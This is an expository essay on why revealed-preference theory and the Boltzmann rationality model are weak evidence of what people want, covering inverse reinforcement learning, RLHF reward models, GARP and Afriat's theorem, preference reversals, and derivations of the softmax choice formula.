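# Limits of Revealed Preferences and Boltzmann Rationality as Measures of What Humans Want

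## How choices came to stand for what people want

In economics, a revealed preference is a preference that an observer ascribes to a person because she chose one option when another was available. Someone who takes an apple and leaves an orange has, on this account, revealed a preference for the apple. The method is attractive because choices can be recorded, so an observer does not need to ask people what they want or trust their answers. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) adopted the method when they began to build systems that learn from human behaviour. They usually amend it to allow for mistakes, by assuming that a person picks the better option most of the time, and more reliably when the difference between the options is large. They call this model Boltzmann rationality, after a distribution in statistical physics.

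Both methods infer what people want from what they do. How well the evidence supports that inference depends on what "want" means, and the word has at least four meanings that are easy to confuse.

### Four meanings of "want"

A woman might stay up watching videos in bed nine nights out of ten, and say each morning that she would rather have slept.

On most nights, she *chooses* the videos. This is a fact about her behaviour and involves no theory of her mind.

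It is less clear what she *prefers*. Mathematically, a preference is an ordering of two options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things that the ordering might describe: a disposition to choose one option over the other, a greater liking for it, or a judgement in its favour, all things considered. If preference means a disposition to choose, she prefers the videos by definition. If it means liking, the answer depends on how much she enjoys the videos at one in the morning, which may not be much. If it means a considered judgement, her morning remark is good evidence that she prefers sleep, although a tired person may underrate how much she enjoyed the night before.

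Her *values* are further from the record. According to *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), values are what people really care about, while preferences rest on their current understanding of the options and goals are often strategies for pursuing a value. The woman may care about her health, or about doing her job well. Her choice between one more video and sleep bears on those values, but nobody could infer them from it.

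A person's *welfare* is what is good for her. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists goods that the most widespread accounts of well-being include, such as physical health, education, autonomy and social relationships. Philosophers disagree about what welfare is, and some identify it with the satisfaction of desire, but on many accounts a person can be mistaken about her own welfare.

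Besides these four, Gabriel's list of things an AI system might aim at includes a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, and her informed preferences, meaning what she would want if she were rational and had the relevant information. An observer cannot infer informed preferences from her behaviour without first correcting for any irrationality or missing information.

### The chain from choice to welfare

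An argument from choice to welfare needs several steps. First, an observer sees that the woman chose the videos when she could have slept, and infers that she prefers the videos. This assumes that she noticed she had a choice and did not act by mistake. Next, the observer combines many such preferences into a ranking, which assumes that she can compare any two options and that her preferences are consistent (if she ranks videos above a book and the book above sleep, she must rank videos above sleep). The observer then assigns a number to each outcome. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences obey certain axioms, these numbers can be chosen so that the person always acts as if maximising their expected value. Finally, the observer assumes that a higher number means a better life.

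The theorem doesn't support that last step. The numbers summarise how she ranks her options, not whether the top-ranked option is good for her. Applied to her nights, the full argument implies that a video player improves her life by automatically starting the next episode, which is hard to reconcile with what she says every morning.

The chain has no separate step for values, so anyone who uses it has to assume that the woman's preferences already reflect whatever she values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values, so an observer who knows only the preference cannot tell how it would carry over to a new situation. A quieter bedroom might change the woman's choice if she watches because she cannot fall asleep, but probably not if she watches because the series is good, and an observer would see the same behavior at night in either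 case.

The approach has survived such objections partly because it is convenient. Gabriel grants that revealed preferences rest on data a machine can access, that they could help it respond appropriately in real time, and that welfare economists have studied them well. But he finds it unclear why they should have any authority over what a machine ought to do. Ignorance and addiction lead people to choose things that harm them, and people who have had few opportunities may come to want less.

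### Where the numbers came from

People tried to measure wants long before AI. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces this history back to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised readers to weigh a good or an evil together with its probability. Jeremy Bentham later argued that everything in life could be weighed, and Frank Ramsey's *Truth and Probability* (1931) gave the idea its first quantitative form. Separately, psychologists studied how rewards shape animal behaviour, and control engineers wrote down a quantity for a machine to minimise, such as the energy it uses.

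An engineer can state what counts as success before the machine starts. Nobody can do this for human preferences, which change with experience, yet AI researchers apply much the same mathematics to them. Lambert and colleagues set out the assumptions that came with this mathematics, including that all preferences and goals are measurable quantities and that a higher measured reward means better behaviour. The vocabulary makes these assumptions easy to miss. A "value" is a numerical estimate of future reward in reinforcement learning but a moral principle in ethics. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) warns that papers in the field use both senses without always distinguishing them.

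### Utility, reward and policy

A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for options the person prefers. If an observer assigns 2 to watching and 1 to sleeping, those numbers are a utility function for the woman's evening.

A reward function works on a finer scale. It gives a number to each state or action, and the sum over time is the utility of the whole course of action:

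$$U(\xi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)$$

Here ξ is a sequence of states *s* and actions *a*, and *R* is the reward at each step. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two more videos have a reward of 3 each, the next day's tiredness has a reward of −8, and going straight to sleep has a total reward of 0. Watching then has a total reward of −2, so sleep is better and she makes a mistake on most nights. If the tiredness has a reward of only −4, watching totals +2 and her choice looks sensible. Whether she seems to be making a mistake can therefore depend on a quantity that no one observes directly.

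Because each reward depends only on the current state and action, a sum of rewards also cannot easily express a wish that stretches over time, such as the wish to keep a promise, unless the state includes the relevant history. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that researchers use "reward" for different things: what is desirable in itself, a biological signal that promotes learning, or a marker that steers a system towards some further goal.

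A policy specifies what an agent does in each situation, or the probability of each action. The woman's policy at bedtime is to watch with probability 0.9 and sleep with probability 0.1. The policy describes her behaviour, while a reward function is supposed to explain it.

### Learning rewards from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies the reward function and the system searches by trial and error for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) defined inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as the reverse problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

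The word "optimal" turns choice into evidence of preference. The method assumes that the person already does what is best by her own standards and infers those standards from her choices. Her nine nights of watching videos therefore count in favour of a reward function that ranks videos above sleep, and her morning remarks are not part of the data. But if watching is strictly better and every night is alike, a perfect maximiser would also have watched on the tenth night. Boltzmann rationality explains the tenth night as a random error, even though it is the one night when she does what she says she wants.

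Some later versions of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) relax the assumption that the human acts as if she were alone. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe a game in which the human's reward function determines the payoff of both a human and a robot, but the robot does not know that function at the start. The human can choose actions that teach the robot, and the robot can try to find out more. The aim is still to maximise the human's reward function, which stands for what she wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) classes the use of IRL under revealed preferences, and suggests that methods which try to remove cognitive biases might count as attempts to recover informed preferences.

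Designers of recommender systems often make a similar assumption with less formal modeling. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, many papers in that field treat the task as showing users the items they are most likely to engage with, presuming that users find these items most rewarding. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) objects that clicking on a link may neither benefit a person nor reflect her values.

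### Learning rewards from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human judgements of its outputs and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which can score any answer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

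A rater usually sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers then fit a reward model so that the marked answers tend to score higher, with the probability of each judgement depending on the difference between the two scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies this as a binary logit model, a standard choice model in economics, with pieces of behaviour in place of goods and the rater in place of the buyer.

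A rater's judgement resembles a purchase, but a buyer lives with what she buys, while a rater, often a paid one, compares texts that may answer someone else's question. Her rating is a stated preference, because she says which text is better without taking either for herself. Lambert also questions whether professional raters, who work from detailed instructions, follow those instructions or their own values. Suppose the woman asks an assistant at one in the morning what to watch next, and one draft reply names a series while another suggests she go to bed. A rater who prefers the first reply has told the developers something about good replies but very little about what this woman wants.

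The comparison also discards a lot of information. Raters sometimes record how strongly they favour an answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce this rating to "better" or "worse" before training. The chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

### Preferentism and how common it is

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a shared set of commitments lies behind these methods. They call it the preferentist approach to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with the values of one or more people. It consists of four theses:

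1. People approximately maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
2. To be rational is to maximise expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
3. An AI system aligned with one person acts so as to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
4. An AI system aligned with several people does the same for their preferences taken in aggregate.

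Most approaches to alignment assume at least two of these related views, but someone can accept one without the others. For example, someone could deny that the woman's behaviour at night maximises anything and still hold that a machine should satisfy her preferences, provided it learns them in some other way. Her case becomes a problem when a designer accepts both the claim about behaviour and the claim about alignment, because the designer then treats what she does at night as the preferences the machine should satisfy.

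Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to measure how widespread such commitments are. They began with four heavily cited papers, gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept 94 in which values were a central concern. Two annotators answered a list of questions about each paper. By their count, 79% of the papers neither defined nor described what they meant by values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87% used utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly, in their technical method. Only 9% based values on principles, and 91% did not refer to any specific group of people whose values the system should follow. As an exception to this vagueness, Smart and colleagues quote the researchers who trained GPT-3 with human feedback, who openly wrote that their procedure matched the model to the stated preferences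 of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers.

The sample probably inflates some of these figures. Three of the four starting papers have human feedback or human preferences in their titles, and a search for papers that cite them will mostly find work in the same tradition. Smart and colleagues concede that the 87% is unsurprising, since utility maximisation is inherent to RLHF. Their screening makes the 79% more striking, however, because it excluded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing.

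Low agreement between the annotators is a more serious weakness. Smart and colleagues report average agreement of around 85%, but the fifteen rows of their table average about 70%. The annotators agreed 51% of the time on whether a paper treats values as static or changing, and 53% of the time on whether its account of values is thin or rich in social context. They agreed in 75% of cases on whether a paper defines value at all, the question behind the 79%, but Cohen's kappa for that question was only 0.22. Kappa corrects for chance agreement and runs from 0 at chance level to 1 for perfect agreement, though it can be low when most answers are the same. The finding that preferences stand in for values is firmer, with 86% agreement and a kappa of 0.47.

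The review also stops at 2024, and practice has changed since. By September 2026 Lambert was describing RLHF as one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Developers still rely on preference data for qualities no program can check, such as tone, style and the many small qualities that make one reply better than another.

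## How revealed preference turns choices into an ordering

By the 1930s most economists explained purchases by supposing that people rank the bundles of goods they can afford and buy the one they rank highest, but nobody could observe the ranking. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), Paul Samuelson complained that even much of the most modern theory showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept", and he proposed to work from observable purchases alone. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces the proposal to a common view at the time that nobody could measure utility, which seemed to leave economics without a firm empirical basis. Samuelson had not set out to recover utility functions, but his successors worked out exactly when an observer can build one from a list of purchases.

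### Two purchases that conflict

Samuelson's condition, which economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference, applies to pairs of purchases. A person who buys one bundle when she could have afforded another must not buy the second bundle when she could afford the first.

Suppose a man buys fruit on two days. On Monday an apple costs 1 and an orange costs 2, and he buys one apple and two oranges, written (1, 2). On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and he buys two apples and one orange, (2, 1).

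| | Cost of (1, 2) | Cost of (2, 1) | He buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, prices (1, 2) | 5 | 4 | (1, 2) |
| Tuesday, prices (2, 1) | 4 | 5 | (2, 1) |

He spends 5 each day, though the other bundle would have cost only 4. On Monday he could have bought (2, 1) and spent the remaining 1 on another apple, so if he prefers more fruit to less, he must rank (1, 2) strictly above (2, 1). By the same reasoning, his choice on Tuesday implies the reverse, and no utility function can rank each bundle strictly above the other.

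The argument depends on the premise that he wants more fruit, and his purchases don't establish that. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out that without some such premise a constant utility function fits any purchases, because a person indifferent between all bundles could buy any of them. Likewise, an observer could explain the woman's one early night in ten by supposing she is indifferent between videos and sleep.

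### From consistent purchases to a utility function

The weak axiom catches only direct reversals. Someone might choose A over B, B over C and C over A without ever reversing a single pair. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends the condition to cycles of any length. Write $p^t$ for the prices on occasion *t* and $x^t$ for the bundle the person buys. She reveals a preference for $x^t$ over $x^s$ if $x^s$ cost no more than $x^t$ at the time:

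$$p^t \cdot x^t \geq p^t \cdot x^s$$

The revealed preference is strict if $x^s$ cost less than the chosen bundle. GARP holds if no chain of revealed preferences that includes a strict one leads from a bundle back to itself.

Anyone who maximises an increasing utility function must satisfy GARP, since a cycle would require some bundle to have a higher utility than itself. The surprising result is the converse, which Sydney Afriat proved in 1967. If a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP, then there is a continuous, increasing utility function on which every purchase was the best the person could afford. Afriat's proof also gives a way to build the function. The observer looks for a number $u^t$ and a positive number $\lambda^t$ for each purchase, such that for every pair of occasions

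$$u^s \leq u^t + \lambda^t \, p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t)$$

A computer can solve these inequalities by linear programming, and they have a solution exactly when the purchases satisfy GARP. The utility of any bundle *x* is then the smallest value of $u^t + \lambda^t p^t \cdot (x - x^t)$ over all purchases *t*.

If the man had bought (2, 1) on Monday and (1, 2) on Tuesday, he would have spent 4 each day, and the other bundle would have cost 5. The two purchases no longer conflict. Setting each *u* to 0 and each λ to 1 solves the inequalities, and for *a* apples and *b* oranges the construction gives

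$$U(a, b) = \min(a + 2b,\; 2a + b) - 4$$

Multiplying the two quantities, so that $U(a, b) = ab$, explains the same purchases equally well. But the two functions rank some bundles differently when he never had the chance to buy them. The first ranks eight apples and one orange above three of each, with scores of 6 and 5, while the second reverses the ranking, with scores of 8 and 9. So although Afriat's theorem guarantees that some ordering fits a consistent buyer's choices, it doesn't identify his actual ordering. More purchases at more varied prices would narrow the possibilities.

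Squaring every value of the utility function *ab* leaves the ranking of bundles unchanged, so we cannot tell from the purchases how much better one bundle is than another. The theorem also gives a concave function, meaning roughly that a mixture of two bundles has at least the average of their utilities. As Dziewulski and colleagues explain, no finite set of purchases at fixed prices could test whether a person's utility is concave, because any such data that fit a person who always wants a little more of something also fit a concave function.

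### How consistent people are

A single contradiction is enough to fail GARP. Researchers usually want to know how badly someone fails, so they calculate how much they would have to shrink the person's budgets to remove the contradictions. In the first version of the fruit example, the man had 5 to spend and rejected a bundle that cost 4. If his budget had been only 4, the rejected bundle would not have been strictly cheaper, and the contradiction would have disappeared. His score on Afriat's index is 4/5, or 0.8, where 1 means perfectly consistent.

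Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, measured this score in 1,182 adults from a Dutch online panel whose members are meant to represent the country's Dutch-speaking population. Each participant made 25 choices about how to divide points between two accounts. For each choice, a line on the screen showed the possible divisions, and its slope determined how many points in one account the participant had to give up for a point in the other. Participants clicked on a division knowing that only one account would pay out and that both were equally likely to be the one. At the end, the computer picked one of the 25 rounds and paid 25 euro cents for each point in the account selected for payment. The researchers judged that the lines crossed often enough to make contradictions easy to detect.

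The average score was 0.881, which means that removing a participant's contradictions would have required cutting budgets by about 12% on average. An earlier laboratory study of 93 Berkeley students and staff found an average of 0.954, even though each participant made 50 choices and so had more chances to contradict themselves. In the Dutch sample, low-income participants needed a cut 3.3 percentage points larger than high-income participants, and older participants needed one 5.1 points larger than younger participants.

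These scores were also correlated with wealth. In the households they could study, Choi and colleagues compared the score of the person who managed the finances with the household's wealth. After they adjusted for income, education, occupation and family structure, a score one standard deviation higher went with 15 to 19% more wealth. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014), the published article, reports the same range. Adding further controls, such as income in earlier years, changed the estimate little. This is still a correlation in a modest sample. The main estimate comes from 517 households and excludes those whose debts exceeded their assets. An analysis that could include them, because it measured wealth in euros, gave a less certain result (p = 0.054). Managing money may also teach people to make consistent choices about it.

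The researchers treat the score as a measure of the quality of a person's decisions, but they say consistency is necessary, not sufficient, for good decisions. Their example is a participant who puts every point into the first account in every round. She is perfectly consistent, since she acts as if only that account mattered. But whatever her attitude to risk, she would do better to choose the second account in rounds where it offers more points, because the two accounts are equally likely to pay.

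Choi and colleagues devised a test for mistakes of this kind. They added 25 imaginary choices to each participant's 25 real ones. Each imaginary choice copied a real one but swapped the two accounts' prices and the points put into them. Swapping the accounts should make no difference to someone who cares only about money, but anyone who had put more points into the more expensive account would now contradict themselves. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. Only 29 of the 1,182 participants almost always chose the same end of the line, so most of this drop must come from less extreme mistakes.

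The test works because the researchers knew that participants ought to want more money at the same odds. An observer has no such knowledge about the woman and her videos. If she had watched on all ten nights, her record would contain no contradictions, though she would have lost more sleep. Choi and colleagues point out in a footnote that people sometimes handle a hard problem by following a simple rule, which can make their choices consistent. The ordering that fits those choices may then differ from their actual preferences.

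### What the chooser believed

Even perfectly consistent choices do not show what a person thought she was choosing. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, gives the example of Shakespeare's Romeo, who takes poison because he wrongly believes that Juliet is dead. An observer who knew Romeo's actual options but not his beliefs would conclude that he preferred death to a life with Juliet.

Beck gives a less tragic case, taken from the philosopher Johanna Thoma. Sam eats a full spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. Someone who infers that she prefers spoonfuls of wasabi will predict her next meal badly. This error will come to light quickly, because Sam is unlikely to make the same mistake again. Other false beliefs can last for years. A man who wrongly believes that a supplement works can buy it every month, buy a little less when the price goes up, and satisfy GARP for the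 rest of his life.

Even a well-informed choice depends on both belief and preference, so the problem isn't limited to occasional mistakes. Someone who carries an umbrella may mind rain only slightly but think it certain, or hate rain but think it unlikely. Beck takes this to show that a preference can't simply be a pattern of choice. If it were, we could work out what people prefer from a full record of their choices alone.

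Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that beliefs matter but argues that economists should account for them by describing options as the chooser understands them. Romeo then chose death over life without Juliet, and Sam chose what she took to be avocado cream. Preference can still be a pattern of choice between options described in this way. Thoma calls this a limited mentalism, and it stops an observer from ascribing an absurd preference to Romeo. However, observers can no longer identify the options from behaviour alone. To know what Romeo chose between, they have to know what he believed. People discover such things by asking, or by working out what information someone had, and Samuelson had hoped to do without that kind of evidence.

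### What else was on offer

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen describes a dinner guest who is offered fruit from a basket. She politely takes nothing if only one apple is left, but takes an apple if there are two. She appears to have broken the weak axiom, because adding an apple she does not take has reversed her ranking of the other apple and nothing.

Someone who takes an apple when there are two but declines the last one need not be confused, because taking the last apple is greedy and taking one of two is not. An economist can make her choices consistent by treating "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving one" as different options. Beck reports a similar case from Thoma's *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*. An agent drinks coffee one day because she prefers the taste, and tea the next because she wants to be calm for an important meeting.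 Her choices are consistent if "tea before an important meeting" counts as a separate option from tea on an ordinary day.

This repair lets an observer make any record of choices satisfy the axioms, because no two occasions are exactly alike and any difference can be counted as making a different option. The man with the fruit might prefer oranges on Mondays and apples on Tuesdays. The woman's tenth night might have been the night before a presentation. If every such difference counts, past choices give no guidance about new ones, because a new occasion always brings new options. For the theory to have any content, someone has to decide which differences matter to the chooser. In Sen's case we decide easily because we know about manners. The choices alone would fit a guest who cares about politeness as well as they fit one who trusts fruit only when there is more than one piece.

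### How the question was put

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments in which people's ranking of the same options changed. They asked people to choose between pairs of bets and, separately, to put a price on each bet. One bet offered a good chance of a modest prize and the other a small chance of a larger one. In an invented example, the safer bet is a 90% chance of winning \$4 and the long shot is a 30% chance of winning \$12, so each is worth \$3.60 on average.

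Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet, but would accept no less than \$3.50 for it and no less than \$5 for the long shot. Her choice ranks the safer bet above the long shot, but her prices rank them the other way. Unlike Sen's guest, she has no obvious reason to want different things on the two occasions. The bets and the odds are the same, and the difference is whether she has to choose or name a price.

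In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that the result did not threaten economic theory. They listed explanations that would make it harmless. Participants might have had too little at stake to think carefully, or named high prices out of habit, as sellers do when they expect to bargain. They might also have been indifferent with no way to say so, or have distrusted psychologists. Grether and Plott designed their experiments to rule out these explanations, using real money for some participants and adding an option to state indifference. The reversals persisted, and real money did not make them rarer. They concluded that the data, taken at face value, conflicted with preference theory itself, but they did not think economists should give up the theory without a better one to replace it.

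A common explanation is that people pay more attention to the size of the prize when they have to name a sum of money, and to the chance of winning when they have to choose. Many psychologists later argued that people often have no stored ranking, but construct one when asked, and that the form of the question affects the result. If people build the ranking from reasons and values, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold, they may weigh those reasons differently when the question draws attention to one of them.

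Preferences are probably constructed to varying degrees. The bets in these experiments are unfamiliar and close in value, so the way a question is put can easily affect which bet people prefer. Few people would change their minds about whether they prefer \$100 to \$1 because someone put the question differently. But the finding limits what a consistency score can show. Choi and colleagues asked all 25 of their questions in the same format, so a participant could score a perfect 1 and still rank the same prospects differently if she had to price them. An observer who gathers choices in only one format needs some further reason to think that people would rank things the same way in another.

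### The defence of revealed preference

Many economists would reply that they never made the claim these examples are meant to refute. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer made this reply most combatively in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, which was circulating by 2006 and was published in 2008. They argue that economics is about choices. In their view, a utility function is a compact description of those choices, not of what goes on in anyone's head, so a brain scan can't refute it. They also argue that standard economics isn't meant to improve people's goals or make people happier. Economists instead take the goals that fit people's choices and study how markets and other institutions perform given those goals.

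A blogger at Econlib (2006) reviewed the essay soon after it came out and agreed that findings in one field cannot contradict a field that studies something else, but thought the two economists came close to settling the dispute by definition. *How mindless is standard economics really?* objects that standard economics already makes meaningful use of evidence other than choices, because parts of the theory have content that no general procedure for observing choices could reveal.

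Thoma's defence is more careful. Beck lists three benefits that she claims for treating preference as a pattern of choice and leaving its causes unspecified. This approach keeps economics separate from psychology and neuroscience. It spares economists from relying on a particular account of how people make decisions, which may turn out to be false. It also lets them apply one theory to agents who make decisions in quite different ways. These are real conveniences. An economist who wants to know how a tax will affect petrol sales has little need to know what drivers feel when they buy petrol.

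Beck answers that an economist can have all this without identifying preference with choice. The economist can define a preference as whatever inner state, together with beliefs, leads a person to choose as they do, without saying what that state consists of. The philosopher Francesco Guala holds a related view, that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have different causes in different agents. Both views also allow preferences to explain choices, which the strict definition does not. If a preference for vegetarian food is just a pattern of choosing it, a diner who says she ordered the falafel because she prefers vegetarian food has explained nothing. Thoma doubts that people have mental preferences as fine-grained as the theory needs, such as one for tea on the morning of a meeting over coffee on the same morning. Beck is not persuaded, but even if Thoma is right,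 her point concerns what economists should mean by "preference" and leaves open whether preferences in that sense are worth satisfying.

Anyone who uses choices to decide what to give people has to face that question, though some need only a forecast. Economists routinely estimate a utility function from people's choices in one set of situations and use it to predict their choices in another. A shopkeeper who wants to avoid unsold stock can do the same without any view about what is good for his customers. False beliefs and changed circumstances can still make his forecast wrong, but he can check it against his sales.

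A designer who wants a system to benefit its users needs more than an accurate forecast. Gul and Pesendorfer's defence cannot justify a video player that starts the woman's next episode for her, because on their account her "preference" for the episode only summarises what she has done, which gives no reason to bring about more of it. A designer who appeals to respect for her choices is relying on a moral principle that revealed preference theory does not supply, and that principle seems to recommend asking her, or letting her start the episode herself, more than acting on a prediction.

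Thoma's version gives the designer a little more information, because someone has to find out what the chooser thought her options were. A servant who had learned only from Romeo's behaviour would fetch him the poison, but one who knew why he wanted it would tell him that Juliet was alive.

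## How the Boltzmann model turns utility into choice probabilities

The woman who watches videos on nine nights out of ten goes to bed early on the tenth. The Boltzmann model allows for either choice on any night and makes the better option more likely:

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta u(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta u(c')}}$$

Here *u(c)* is the utility of option *c*, and the sum runs over every option she has. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably she picks the best one. At β = 0, all options are equally likely, whatever their utilities. As β grows, she becomes more likely to pick the best option, and in the limit she is the perfect maximiser of early inverse reinforcement learning. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) also allows a negative β, which describes someone who tends to pick the worst option.

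With only two options, the odds depend on the difference between their utilities:

$$\frac{P(\text{videos})}{P(\text{sleep})} = e^{\beta\,(u(\text{videos}) - u(\text{sleep}))}$$

The woman's odds are 9 to 1, so β times the difference must equal the natural logarithm of 9, which is about 2.2.

### What the 2.2 measures

Her record determines only the product of β and the difference in utility between videos and sleep. If β is 2.2, videos are better than sleep by 1. If β is 0.1, they are better by 22. In the first case she has a mild preference and acts on it fairly reliably, while in the second she cares a great deal but chooses erratically. She watches on nine nights out of ten in both cases, so ten thousand more nights of data would not distinguish them.

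Researchers deal with this by fixing one of the two quantities in advance. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the usual model of raters' judgements follows from a more general one only if we assume that the scale of the noise equals 1. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) instead require everyone's utilities to lie between 0 and 1, which limits how much more one person can care than another.

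The choice of scale matters when comparing two people. Suppose the woman's husband watches videos on only six nights out of ten. His product is ln 1.5, or about 0.4. He may care less about the videos than she does, or he may care just as much and be more easily distracted from them. Someone deciding which of the two should have the only screen in the house cannot tell from these numbers who would miss it more.

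The model can compare the utility differences behind one person's choices if β stays the same throughout. Suppose the woman picks videos over a book 90% of the time and the book over a crossword 75% of the time. Multiplying each utility difference by β gives ln 9 and ln 3, so the first difference is twice the second. The model also predicts that she will pick videos over the crossword at odds of 27 to 1, or about 96% of the time, which an observer can check.

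Revealed preference gives only a ranking. The Boltzmann model also estimates how strong her preferences are, and it infers this entirely from her mistakes. If she had never picked the book over the videos, her record would put no upper limit on how much better the videos are. And if she is less attentive when choosing between books and crosswords, the two-to-one ratio is wrong.

### Four derivations of one formula

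In 1959, the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the formula's basic form from an axiom that, roughly, the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is on offer. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) explains that under this axiom each option has a positive number *v*, its desirability, and the person chooses it with probability *v* divided by the total for all options. Writing *v* as an exponential gives the Boltzmann formula. But any positive number can be written as an exponential, so this step tells us nothing about the person unless we also assume that the exponent is her utility. Luce's axiom would fit just as well if *v* itself were her utility. Odds of 9 to 1 for videos over sleep would then mean that videos are nine times as good as sleep, rather than better by 2.2 on some scale.

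In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden gave a derivation that starts from a person who always chooses what is best at the time. Each option has a fixed utility plus a random amount that changes from occasion to occasion, and she takes the option with the highest total. Suppose the random amounts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the chance of a value below *x* is exp(−e^(−βx)). To find the probability that option *i* wins, take the chance that its total is *x*, multiply by the chance that every other total is lower, and add up over all values of *x*:

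$$P(i) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \beta e^{-\beta(x-u_i)} \exp\Big(-e^{-\beta x}\sum_j e^{\beta u_j}\Big)\,dx = \frac{e^{\beta u_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta u_j}}$$

Economists usually interpret the random part as factors they didn't observe, such as a traveller's appointments, rather than mistakes by the traveller. On that reading, the woman slept on the tenth night for a reason nobody recorded, not by mistake, and β reflects the observer's ignorance as well as her reliability.

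Another derivation uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced this approach to inverse reinforcement learning in 2008. They considered distributions over routes that matched the average features of the routes people had taken, such as the distance on highways, and picked the one with the highest entropy. In that distribution, the probability of a route is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features, and they treated that sum as the reward.

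Jeon and colleagues apply the same principle to Herbert Simon's idea that people "satisfice", or settle for something good enough. They assume that a person's choices fall short of the best option by a fixed amount on average. Suppose videos are worth 2, a book 1 and sleep 0, and the woman falls short by 0.5 on average. She could do this by splitting her nights equally between videos and the book, or by watching on three nights out of four and sleeping on the fourth. Of all the patterns that fit, the one with the highest entropy gives videos 61.6%, the book 26.8% and sleep 11.6%, which is the Boltzmann distribution with β at about 0.83. A larger shortfall gives a smaller β.

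Jeon and colleagues conclude that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent, and that the formula adds no further assumption about how people choose. This seems too strong, because their proof represents satisficing only by an average shortfall, whereas Simon's satisficer stops at the first acceptable option. If the woman always comes across the book first and finds it acceptable, she will read every night, even though reading is her second-best option. The formula cannot reproduce this, because no positive β makes a second-best option the most likely one. Maximum entropy is a sensible rule for an observer who knows only the average, but it is not evidence that people's choices are spread out in this way.

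Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun (2013) start from the cost of thinking. As Cundy and Filan (2018) explain in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the agent in their model begins with some initial probability of taking each option and spends effort to change it, trading the gain in utility against the distance it moves. If *P₀* is the initial probability, the best compromise is

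$$P(c) \propto P_0(c)\, e^{\beta u(c)}$$

An agent that starts out indifferent has the same *P₀* for every option, so the term cancels and leaves the Boltzmann formula. The woman is probably not indifferent when she picks up her phone. If habit alone gives videos a 90% chance, her record matches what the model predicts for someone who finds videos and sleep equally good. An observer who left out *P₀* would attribute the whole 2.2 to preference.

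The four accounts predict the same choices in their simplest forms, so we can't tell from her record which one is right. They give different explanations of the tenth night, when she may have made a mistake, had a good reason that nobody saw, or just not thought very hard.

### From two options to reward models

When there are two options and β is 1, the formula becomes the model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons:

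$$P(\text{first beats second}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Most reward models in RLHF use this formula, with the scores *r* fitted to the raters' choices. If raters favour one answer over another 90% of the time, the two answers' scores end up about 2.2 apart.

Jeon and colleagues extend the same formula to many other kinds of behaviour. Someone who demonstrates a task to a robot chooses one movement from all those she could have made. Someone who switches a robot off chooses to have it stop where it is rather than finish what it was doing. In each case the designer must decide what the options were and which robot behaviour each one stands for. The robot can then update its beliefs about the reward as it would after a comparison.

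The formula makes four assumptions, whatever behaviour it is applied to. Mistakes are random, so a better option is always more likely to be chosen than a worse one. Mistakes become rarer as more is at stake. The odds of choosing one option over another do not change when a similar option is added. The observer knows which options the person was choosing between.

The Boltzmann model treats mistakes as random, so when β is positive, whatever the woman does most often counts as what she prefers. Models of particular biases, such as impatience, don't assume that mistakes are random.

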